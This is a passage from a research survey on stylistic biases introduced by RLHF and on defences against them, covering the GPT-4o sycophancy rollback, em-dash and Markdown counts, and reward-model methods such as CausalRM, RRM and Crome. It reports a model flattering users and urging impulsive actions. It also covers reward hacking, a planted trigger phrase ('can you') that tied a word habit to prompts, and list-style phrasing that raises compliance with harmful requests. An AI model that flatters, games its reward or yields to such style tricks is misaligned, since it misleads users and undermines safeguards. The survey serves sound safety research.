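These explanations are conjectures, but researchers could test them by measuring the pressure on each trait separately in each context. Apollo Research published a framework for such measurements, Trait Selection Decomposition, and its developers report checking it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Applying it to training records with and without the Nerdy prompt might show whether goblins spread because nothing opposed them or because the model never linked them to the prompt.

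### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, this happened because a competing reward lost its influence. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

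OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account, attributes the problem to a combination of changes. GPT-4o's reinforcement learning used several weighted reward signals. The update combined candidate improvements in the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

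This can happen even if the effects of separate changes on reward simply add up. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake earns 0.25 less reward than correcting it, and three changes each raise the reward for agreement by 0.1. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the model initially agrees 20% of the time, the odds formula gives an optimal agreement rate of 2% without the changes and about 5% with any one of them. With all three, agreement earns 0.05 more than correction and the rate rises to 29%. A team that tests each change separately would see three small increases and might approve them all.

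Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was not fully independent of the training, because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI looked at in such trials, and the update had just added them to the reward. A good result could therefore mean simply that training had raised those ratings.

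The rollback undid every change together, so it is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it does not show that the thumbs reward in particular was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining with every change except the thumbs reward would have tested that explanation, but the published accounts report no such run. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to adding tests for sycophancy. The goblins appeared about six months later, without a sharp fall in any test score that would have revealed them.

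### Em dashes and Markdown in released models

Outsiders can't audit training records, but they can sample text from released models and count features such as em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set without restrictions and another after being told to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

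| Model | No restriction | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 wrote within the human range. The instruction removed headings, bullets and bold text almost completely from every model, but its effect on em dashes varied greatly between models. In a further test, Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes. GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 1.57, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced none.

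Freeburg proposes that the em dash is a remnant of Markdown. In his account, models read huge amounts of Markdown in which dashes mark boundaries, and preference training then strengthens or weakens the resulting habit. The em dash survives a ban on formatting because it is also ordinary punctuation. Others have suggested that the habit comes from digitised nineteenth-century books, or that raters think em dashes look educated. Counting dashes in the output of finished models can't show which account is right. Freeburg concedes that his own is hard to refute, since it can explain a high rate as amplification by fine-tuning and a low rate as suppression.

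The differences between companies are stronger evidence that something in development sets the rate. But they don't isolate the effect of reward, because the companies' models also differ in pretraining data, demonstrations and default settings, and Freeburg uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of post-training. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 could reflect a deliberate correction by OpenAI, but the two models are several generations apart, so other changes could also explain it.

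Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, seems to find the opposite for em dashes. He compared 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models with large samples of pretraining text, and the models on average used em dashes at only 18% of the rate in that text. Most of the 13 are small open models, including several from the Llama family. The two Llama models in Freeburg's study wrote no em dashes. GPT-4o Mini, which both studies include, used them about 29% more often than the human baseline in each. The match is this close partly by luck, because the baselines are very different kinds of text.

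Averages can mislead about Markdown too. Mahapatra reports that models use headers at about 169 times the baseline rate on average, but one small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, used them at about 2,100 times the baseline. The other twelve average about 8 times. The averages for bullet points (31 times the baseline) and numbered lists (19 times) depend less on a single model.

Mahapatra argues that much of the excess comes from what people ask models to write. Pretraining text includes stories, forum posts and code, whereas users mostly ask for explanations, which have more headings and lists even when people write them. Once a model starts a list, it is also likely to add another item. Both effects could raise the counts of headings and lists even if no reward had favoured formatting.

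### Pretrained models as a baseline

With open models, researchers can at least compare the instruction-tuned version with the pretrained model it came from. This is much less precise than a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, because it measures the combined effect of every tuning stage.

Mahapatra compared four such pairs, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that alignment training does not make the stylistic distortion worse. Each figure below is a ratio to the baseline text, averaged over 24 features.

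| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A test on only 24 features, a few of them very large, can easily miss a real change. These data are better read as inconclusive, since they do not rule out a large change.

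Freeburg compared the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning reduced formatting. The pretrained model produced 28 Markdown features in ten essays, and the tuned model produced 5. The pretrained model also used four em dashes and the tuned model used none, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would fall in the pretrained model's text about 5% of the time, and more often if em dashes cluster in a few essays.

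*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures a different kind of change, in how many tokens a model might plausibly write next. It defines the *branching factor* as $e^{\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the model's average uncertainty (entropy) per token. A factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Alignment tuning typically reduced the factor two- to fivefold, and as much as tenfold at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2. The paper suggests that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable continuations that the pretrained model could already produce, which fits the theory that training amplifies what the policy sometimes writes.

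This narrowing can happen without any change in a feature's overall rate. A pretrained model might use bullets half the time on every prompt, while its tuned version always uses them on half the prompts and never uses them on the rest. The bias rate would be 50% for both, but the tuned model would be far more predictable. Mahapatra's null result, even if it held up, would therefore not contradict the fall in the branching factor.

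*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on how much each reply reused the grammar of the text it answered. In every pair, the tuned model's replies shared more grammatical structures with that text. They also shared more with unrelated texts, because they contained more structures that could match. Once the analysis held the structure of the replies constant, the pretrained models reused more of the grammar of the text they answered. A tuned model may therefore mirror the grammar of a slang request less than its pretrained version would, even if its reply shares more structures with the request.

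## Defences that change the reward model

A policy trained against a reward model that rewards bullets will tend to use more of them, so many researchers try to correct the reward model first. The correction must remove the effect of form on the score without losing information about content. Most papers judge success by how often the new reward model picks the better answer in a benchmark. Results from policies trained or selected with the reward model are stronger evidence, but fewer papers report them, and very few count stylistic features in the policies' outputs.

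### Scoring length separately

The first methods dealt with length alone. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) trained two networks, called experts, whose combined scores had to predict the preference labels. The experimenters scrambled much of the meaning in the smaller expert's input so that it would learn mainly about length. This weakened the training pressure on the larger expert to score length, and PPO used only the larger expert's score as its reward.

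ODIN (2024) used one network with two outputs, called the length head and the quality head, whose scores add up to the reward. Training makes the length head's score rise with the length of the answer and keeps the quality head's score uncorrelated with length. The policy then trains on the quality head's score alone.

Both methods require developers to name the unwanted feature in advance, and both can remove useful information along with it. If longer answers in the data really are more complete, a quality score with no correlation to length must undervalue completeness.

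### Compressing what the reward model uses

InfoRM (2024) tries to discard irrelevant features without naming them. It compresses the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, $h$, into a smaller code, $z$, and computes the score from that code. Training maximises

$$I(z; r) - \lambda\, I(h; z)$$

where $r$ is the preference and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The code earns credit for predicting preferences and pays a cost, weighted by $\lambda$, for everything it retains. A detail that does not help to predict preferences should therefore disappear.

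*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a method called CausalRM, which produces two codes and computes the reward from only one. A second scorer predicts preferences from the other code, and training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. A further training term requires that the original representation can be rebuilt from the two codes together.

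This objective does not mark length or stock phrases as irrelevant. If chosen answers are usually longer, length helps to predict preferences, so the objective favours keeping it in the code that sets the reward and removing it from the other code. CausalRM can exclude such a feature only if the compression penalty for keeping it outweighs the little it adds to the other evidence.

Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. They trained reward models on the altered pairs, then tested them on pairs where a random 30% of answers had the opening. The standard reward model picked the better answer 59.2% of the time, down from 70.6% without the added openings. Always choosing the answer with the opening when only one had it would have lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The actual drop was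 11.4 points, so the model probably relied heavily on the opening and learned less about everything else.

CausalRM lost only 1.7 points and InfoRM lost 4.0. ODIN, adapted to target the opening, reached 66.7%, about the same as InfoRM's 66.8%, although InfoRM was given no information about which feature to remove. Compression seems to provide most of the protection. Removing CausalRM's two compression terms lowered its accuracy from 70.6% to 46.0%, while replacing its two codes with one lowered it only to 66.8%.

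Yang and colleagues ran PPO three times for each method, using reward models trained on ordinary data rather than these deliberately biased ones. The table shows the resulting policies' accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Reward model used in PPO | GSM8K and MATH | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
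| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones and has no separate step for removing style. It still achieved most of CausalRM's gain over the standard reward model, so measuring quality better may matter more here than removing irrelevant features.

InfoRM's collapse was partly due to the form of the policy's responses. As PPO continued, the policy often cut its solutions short and left out the box for the final answer, and the grading program marked any answer without a box as wrong.

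In dialogue, a judge from the Qwen family preferred the CausalRM policy to the standard one in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard policy in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. Yang and colleagues do not report the length or formatting of these answers, so the result does not show that the CausalRM policy's style drifted less.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to identify an answer's content by training a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone. Answers to one prompt share a subject but vary in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject. The reward model then learns to score an answer lower when the reconstruction is poor.

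With best-of-8 sampling, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, while the raw win rate stayed at 41.0% and answers became about 3% shorter. The method has difficulty with refusals, which often contain little about the subject of the request. Accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller of two reward models and from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger. Lu and colleagues did not test the method with PPO, where a policy might learn to increase its reward by repeating the question.

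### Equal scores for equal content

Another approach is to show the reward model pairs of texts that deserve the same score. *reWordBench*, which found that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of most reward models, also proposes a remedy. It has Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training answer $y$ into $\tilde y$, then minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

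Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, set to 10, is the weight on giving the two versions equal scores.

Suppose half the training answers have bullets, those answers get ratings one point higher, and the reward model can detect only the bullets. Without the second term, it would learn to score bulleted answers one point higher. If the paraphrases remove the bullets, minimising the full loss reduces this advantage to 1/21 of a point. The reduction is the same whether raters liked the bullets themselves or the better advice that came with them. If the paraphrases keep the bullets, the second term does not reduce the advantage.

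The remedy involved a similar trade-off on ordinary chat comparisons, lowering the reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original texts but raising it from 78.3% to 82.6% on altered ones. The researchers also tested the reward model without PPO, using it to choose the best of 64 answers and to select answers for fine-tuning. A judge preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. The researchers also tried paraphrasing prompts instead of answers, but this worked less well in early experiments, so the remedy offers little direct help with slang or other changes to the style of requests.

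*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, uses answers to other prompts instead of paraphrases to add two kinds of pair to the preference data. If only one answer in a pair belongs to the prompt, it is labelled the better one. If neither belongs, the pair is labelled a tie. For the sleep question, a bulleted answer about tax returns and a plain one about packing would tie, which gives the reward model evidence against rewarding bullets for their own sake.

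DPO policies had a length-controlled win rate of 33.5% when trained with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% when trained with RRM. This is encouraging evidence about overall quality, though the measure corrects only for length. The method is also limited because its ties involve only answers unrelated to the prompt, so a flexible reward model could learn to ignore bullets in irrelevant answers and still reward them in relevant ones.

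*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains the reward model on additional comparisons between relevant answers. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Crome labels the better version as the chosen answer. These rewrites can change style too, since a clearer answer may also be longer, so Crome also places the pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.

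Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to compare Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM. At N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28.1% of the time and the standard model's 13.9%, with the rest tied. At N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Ties became less common with more candidates, but Crome won about two thirds of the untied comparisons at every N. Its results against RRM were almost identical, which suggests that RRM selected responses no better than the standard model did in this experiment.

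Crome's largest gains over RRM in reward-model accuracy were on safety and reasoning, while its results on the harder chat comparisons were mixed. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases as the tied pairs. These helped, but other kinds of tied pairs did better on both benchmarks. The researchers point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that it may not vary style in the ways a real policy does.

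### Training against attacks

During RLHF, the policy keeps changing its answers in ways that raise the score, so the reward model may need to withstand answers that exploit its weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trains reward models on altered answers, with changes such as typos, word swaps chosen to raise the score, and inserted unrelated sentences. Training adds a penalty whenever the altered answer scores higher than the original. The combined method also makes small changes to the numerical representations of words, in the direction that most increases the reward model's error.

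The tests allowed the attack up to 512 edits to make a rejected answer outscore the chosen one. With typos and similar simple edits, the attack's success rate fell from 93.3% against an ordinary reward model to 62.7% against one with combined training. With natural-sounding word replacements suggested by a language model, it fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although the attack needed more edits on average. A policy that writes fluent text is more likely to find these word replacements than the simple edits.

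Training reward models to give paraphrases equal scores offered little protection in these tests, and typo attacks still succeeded 92.7% of the time. This does not contradict *reWordBench*, which applied fixed changes without searching for the ones that raised the score most. Paraphrase training may make a reward model less sensitive to accidental differences in wording but still leave it vulnerable to attacks that search for high-scoring changes.

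Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B with REINFORCE++-baseline, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. They put the rewards on a common scale to compare the runs. Policies trained against the more robust reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy, with a lower KL divergence per token.

A judge also slightly preferred these policies. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy from the most strongly trained reward model won 46.5% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 42.5%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between prompts, not between training runs.

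That reward model predicted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, but it produced the preferred policy. This supports judging a reward model by the policies it trains. The lower KL divergence is only indirect evidence about style, because the researchers did not count bullets, bold text or any other feature in the policies' answers.

### A test with a known habit

Hahm and colleagues tested three mitigations, InfoRM, RRM and WARM, and counted a stylistic feature, the word "AI". WARM, a method from 2024, trains several reward models with different settings and averages their weights. The trials used a policy whose good answers nearly always contained the word and whose other answers were very bad, so its preference pairs give a reward model strong evidence for the word and almost none against it.

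Before PPO, the policy used the word in 19.4% of its answers. With WARM, that share reached 100%, and the win rate against the starting policy rose above 0.9. With InfoRM and RRM, the share rose more slowly, but the policies also improved much less.

A simple calculation shows how closely the two measures are connected. Suppose all answers with the word are equally good and all those without it are equally bad. A policy that uses the word in a share $b$ of its answers then has a win rate of

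$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - 0.194}{2}$$

if ties count as half a win. Each percentage point of bias that a defence prevents then costs half a point of win rate.

| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the version with "AI" scored higher | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate reached | Win rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
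| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The formula is crude, but it fits WARM well and slightly overestimates InfoRM and RRM. There is therefore no sign that either of those two methods improved the answers beyond what the spread of the word would explain.

Their lower bias rates may also be temporary. In matched pairs, RRM scored responses with the word an average of 0.27 points higher. With the tiny KL penalty in these experiments, even that difference would lead the optimal policy to use the word in nearly every response. RRM and InfoRM may have only slowed the policy's progress towards that optimum.

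Neither matched pairs nor best-of-N sampling would have shown a developer that InfoRM would limit the word most under PPO. WARM had the strongest preference for the word in matched pairs, and the word also spread fastest under WARM, but the matched pairs ranked InfoRM and RRM in the wrong order. InfoRM scored the version with the word higher more often than RRM or the undefended reward model did, at 76.9%, yet its policy ended with the lowest bias rate. In best-of-N sampling, bias and win rates rose almost identically for all three defences.

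### Why the labels cannot separate the word from quality

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data cannot always reveal whether labellers are responding to a superficial feature. A simplified version of their argument takes two answers to one prompt. Let $S$ be how much better the first answer is and $A$ how much more of the feature it has. Suppose the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(w_S S + w_A A)$, where $w_S$ and $w_A$ are the weights on quality and on the feature. If the two differences always keep the same proportion, so that $A = cS$, then

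$$w_S S + w_A A = (w_S + c\,w_A)\,S$$

Only the sum $w_S + c\,w_A$ affects the predictions. A reward model that puts weight only on quality and one that also puts weight on the word can therefore fit the labels equally well, and collecting more pairs of the same kind cannot show which is right.

The pairs in the tampering experiment came close to this extreme, so InfoRM could not discard the word, which was an excellent predictor of the labels. Compression may even have favoured the word, since detecting it takes far less information than judging advice. WARM averages reward models, which can cancel errors that differ between them, but its models all learned from the same pairs and could share a preference for the word.

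RRM added pairs in which the word was less informative about which answer was chosen. Among pairs where only one answer had the word, that answer was chosen 99.7% of the time in the original data and about 72% of the time in RRM's enlarged dataset. The link remained strong because the enlarged dataset included the original comparisons.

### More rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect new preference pairs as the policy changes, a procedure called iterative RLHF. In each round, Hahm and colleagues had the best policy so far answer 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 compare the answers, and added the resulting preference pairs to the earlier data. They trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset, then ran PPO again from the original policy.

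The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. The win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round, so the protection again came with a loss of quality.

The new data contained almost no counterexamples. By the fifth round, the share of pairs with the word only in the chosen answer had fallen from 41.21% to 16.88%, but the dataset had tripled in size, so the number of these pairs rose from about 2,100 to about 2,600. In both rounds, about six pairs had the word only in the rejected answer.

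Most of the added pairs had the word in both answers, because the policies that generated them used it almost all the time. The word cannot explain the choice in such a pair, so the reward model has to learn from some difference in quality. This is probably why its preference for the word weakened. It is less clear why the policy improved more slowly. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, which helps little when the starting policy's answers are mostly terrible.

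### Detecting the two kinds of answer

Hahm and colleagues also propose a way to detect tampering without knowing the word, based on the unusual gap between the policy's good and bad answers. For each prompt, the policy generates 512 answers, and a language model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its content.

The program splits the answers into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves. It uses 256 of the answers to find the direction in the numerical representation that best separates the two halves. It then places the other 256 answers along that direction and applies the dip test, which checks whether values form more than one cluster. The program flags the prompt if the p-value is below 0.01.

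The detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the prepared policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the phrase that triggered the habit. The method therefore clearly distinguished the prepared policy from the ordinary one and provided a useful clue to the trigger.

The detector was much less reliable for individual prompts. Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but this figure is the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms. If it refers to the same 200 prompts, about 28 of the 50 flagged prompts lacked the trigger, and the detector found about 22 of the 39 prompts that had it. The usual false positive rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that were flagged, would then be about 17%.

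Some false alarms probably arose because the reward model separated better answers from worse ones even when none contained the word. A habit such as using bullets would be harder to detect, since most models' bulleted and plain answers differ only slightly in quality and may not form separate clusters. The method also takes a lot of computation, because 200 prompts require more than 100,000 answers.

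### What would separate style from quality

Developers can use a detector to find where to look, but the reward model still needs pairs that distinguish the two explanations. One solution is to add a pair of answers that differ by a minimal edit and label it a tie. If the two answers are equally good and only one contains the word, then $S$ is zero and $A$ is not, so the tie implies that $w_A$ is zero. This requires that someone already suspects the word and that the edit leaves the quality unchanged.

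A pair can also keep the style fixed while the quality changes. Then $A$ is zero, and the choice shows how much weight to put on $S$. Crome's rewrites are meant to produce such pairs without anyone having to name the unwanted feature. They would help only if the rewriting model left the word in both versions. Hahm and colleagues did not test Crome.

Better training pairs would correct the reward model, but the word would still be correlated with quality in the policy's own answers, as it was when the word spread under outside reward models. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are good and contain the word, 1% are good without it, and the rest are bad. Training that removed the bad answers and treated the good ones equally would leave the word in about 95% of answers. If the reward model also gave good answers without the word an extra 0.61 points, the optimal share of answers containing the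 word would fall to about 4% at $\beta = 0.1$. However, if the policy never wrote a good answer without the word, no change to the reward model could make such answers more common.

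## Defences that change the data or the policy update

Developers can change the reward model's training data, the policy's training prompts, or how each policy update uses the reward score, all without changing the reward model's design. Only some tests of these methods measured style, while others measured safety, reasoning or general reward hacking. None of the results below comes from PPO.

### Deleting formatted answers

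Deleting every preference pair that contains bold text or lists seems the simplest way to stop a reward model from favouring them, and it removed most of the measured preference when Zhang and colleagues tried it. Without filtering, a reward model chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With filtering, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. Another reward model in the same paper, trained on data filtered in apparently the same way, still chose bold 57.5% of the time, but the 49.0% result makes this weak evidence of a remaining bias.

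It also removed 57% of the pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 92.2% for ordinary chat and from 83.1% to 75.5% for safety. Lists account for most of the lost pairs because they are roughly twenty times as common as bold text in these data. Zhang and colleagues did not delete a random 57% of pairs for comparison, so the fall could come from having less data or from losing the kinds of question people answer with lists. A reward model with a separate output for formatting, like ODIN's for length, was trained on all the pairs and reached 50.5% and 53.0% with almost no loss of accuracy.

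Deletion also leaves the reward model without evidence against formatting. In logistic regression on the differences between answers, training never sets the weight of a feature that appears in no pair, because the difference in that feature is always zero. The reward model may then score bulleted answers by how much they resemble other text it has learned to favour. This could be one reason why DPO with the filtered reward model still increased bold text and lists.

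Filtering a preference dataset does not remove similar examples from the model's other training data. Bhalla and colleagues searched a preference dataset for text patterns typical of questionable fan fiction and deleted the matches, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before DPO began.

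### Pairs in which the styled answer loses

Developers can add preference pairs that count against a feature instead of removing examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The labels stayed the same, so in these pairs only the rejected answer had the feature. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned existing reward models on the mixture.

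Averaged over five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The averages combine very different results for individual features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models chose lists about as often as people did and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did.

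This design risks overcorrecting because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer is structured, and that answer wins 655 of them, the rate in the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. If the reward model could detect only structure, it would score structured answers 0.64 points higher. Adding 310 pairs in which the structured answer loses would reduce the gap to zero. Adding 655 would reverse it to −0.42, and the reward model would then penalise lists even where readers want them. Adding the feature to the chosen answer in an equal number of pairs would avoid this reversal but weaken the correction.

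These results are probably close to the best case, because GPT-4o wrote the edits for both the training and test pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models.

### Safety examples in a matching style

Restyled training data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "create a list of" from harmful requests in seven benchmarks and gave both versions to 36 models. Thirty-two of the models complied more often when the request included the phrase. Removing the phrase often leaves only a noun phrase, which a model may not treat as a request, but the effect also appeared in a separate test with added style phrases.

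Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or poems. This increased the model's compliance with harmful requests, most of all when those requests asked for the same style as the training data. The model had apparently learned to associate the style with requests it should fulfil.

The SafeStyle defence rewrites a few safety examples in the style of the fine-tuning data and adds them to that data. Fifty such examples were enough for 10,000 instructions in one style. The table shows, in percentage points, how much fine-tuning changed the Llama model's rate of compliance with harmful requests in the training style.

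| Safety data added | List | Poem | Legal document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 |
| Examples in their original styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 |
| Examples in the matching style | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.6 |

Matching the style made little difference for lists but a large one for poems and legal documents. Xiao and colleagues tested six defences across three models and six styles, and SafeStyle nearly always had the lowest compliance.

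The method protects refusals but does not try to stop the model from adopting the style. Xiao and colleagues tested it only with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning on a pool of slang prompts, the equivalent would be to add harmful requests in slang and use a reward model that scores refusals higher.

### Training on altered prompts

If slang should not change an answer, developers can train the policy to answer a request the same way with or without it. The closest experiment, *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), changed the content of prompts instead of their style. It added irrelevant facts about the user, such as age or occupation, to questions about matters like careers and ethical dilemmas, and measured how much each fact changed the model's stated reasoning. The paper calls this change drift, meaning a difference between two answers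 from one policy, not between a policy and its clean-trained baseline.

A language model labels each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value. A program then aligns the sequence of labels with the sequence from another answer and counts the mismatches. The score is 0 when the sequences match and at most 1.

Fang and colleagues trained three small models on the altered prompts. In GRPO, the reward was higher when an answer's sequence of values resembled that of a good reference answer, and when the answer marked its steps and conclusion in the required format. In DPO, the chosen answers dismissed the irrelevant fact, while the rejected answers were less helpful and either were sidetracked by it or did not say it was irrelevant. On Qwen3-4B, the mismatch score fell from 0.242 to 0.224 with the better GRPO reward and to 0.204 with the better DPO data. On Gemma2-2B, the best GRPO run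 lowered it from 0.309 to 0.186.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from ignoring the user's details, because each model was compared with itself before this training, not with a matching run on unaltered prompts. When Fang and colleagues removed the format reward from the better GRPO run on Qwen3-4B, training lowered the score only to 0.235. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on rewarding the answer's structure, and answers with clearly marked steps may be easier to label consistently.

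Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. On Qwen3-4B, even mentions of bereavement or serious illness raised the mismatch score only 23% above the level this ordinary variation produces. So training that made answers more uniform would lower the score even if the user's details still had the same influence.

Human ratings support DPO more than GRPO. The share of answers that raters judged free of distraction rose by 3 to 12 points on all three models under DPO. Under GRPO it fell by 15 points on Phi-4-mini, although that model's mismatch score had improved. But Qwen3-4B's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 52.9% to 46.8% with the better DPO data.

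Before DPO, Fang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the chosen and rejected answers in the same format, so that formatting would not predict which answer was chosen. Compared with DPO on the original pairs, this lowered the mismatch score by about 0.1 on Gemma and 0.09 on Phi-4-mini, but by only 0.003 on Qwen. These differences imply that DPO on the original pairs left Gemma and Phi-4-mini with higher mismatch scores than before training. The rewriting may also have improved the content, so the format alone may not explain the benefit.

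An experimenter could adapt the method to slang by rewarding the policy for using bullets equally often in answers to slang and formal versions of a request. Matching the answers would make sense for formatting but not always for tone, because a casual request may deserve a casual reply. Fang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping only questions for which human annotators judged the user's details irrelevant.

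### A larger KL penalty

Increasing $\beta$ limits how much training changes any stylistic habit, even one that nobody has identified. By the odds formula, training to the optimum changes a feature's log-odds by $d/\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves the change, including for features that developers want.

Suppose bullets appear in 20% of answers before RLHF and add 0.61 to the score. Keeping their share at or below 25% would require a $\beta$ of at least 2.1. Suppose a correct solution method also starts at 20% but adds 2 points. Training to the optimum would raise its share to almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to about 39% with $\beta = 2.1$. A larger $\beta$ also preserves any overuse of bullets that the model learned in supervised fine-tuning.

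In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues tested several penalties with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model, which they kept out of training, as a proxy for human judgement.

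With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, quality collapsed according to the larger reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, quality rose until the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reached about 100, then fell while the training reward kept rising. The final policy beat human-written summaries in 21.0% of comparisons, up from 15.7% before reinforcement learning. The study shows that a weak penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking, but it did not measure formatting.

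### Updates that a small change would reverse

Ono and colleagues also propose SignCert-PO, which reduces the influence of answers whose scores are unreliable. If an answer's advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy the wrong way. SignCert-PO estimates the smallest change to the reward model that would reverse the sign of each answer's advantage.

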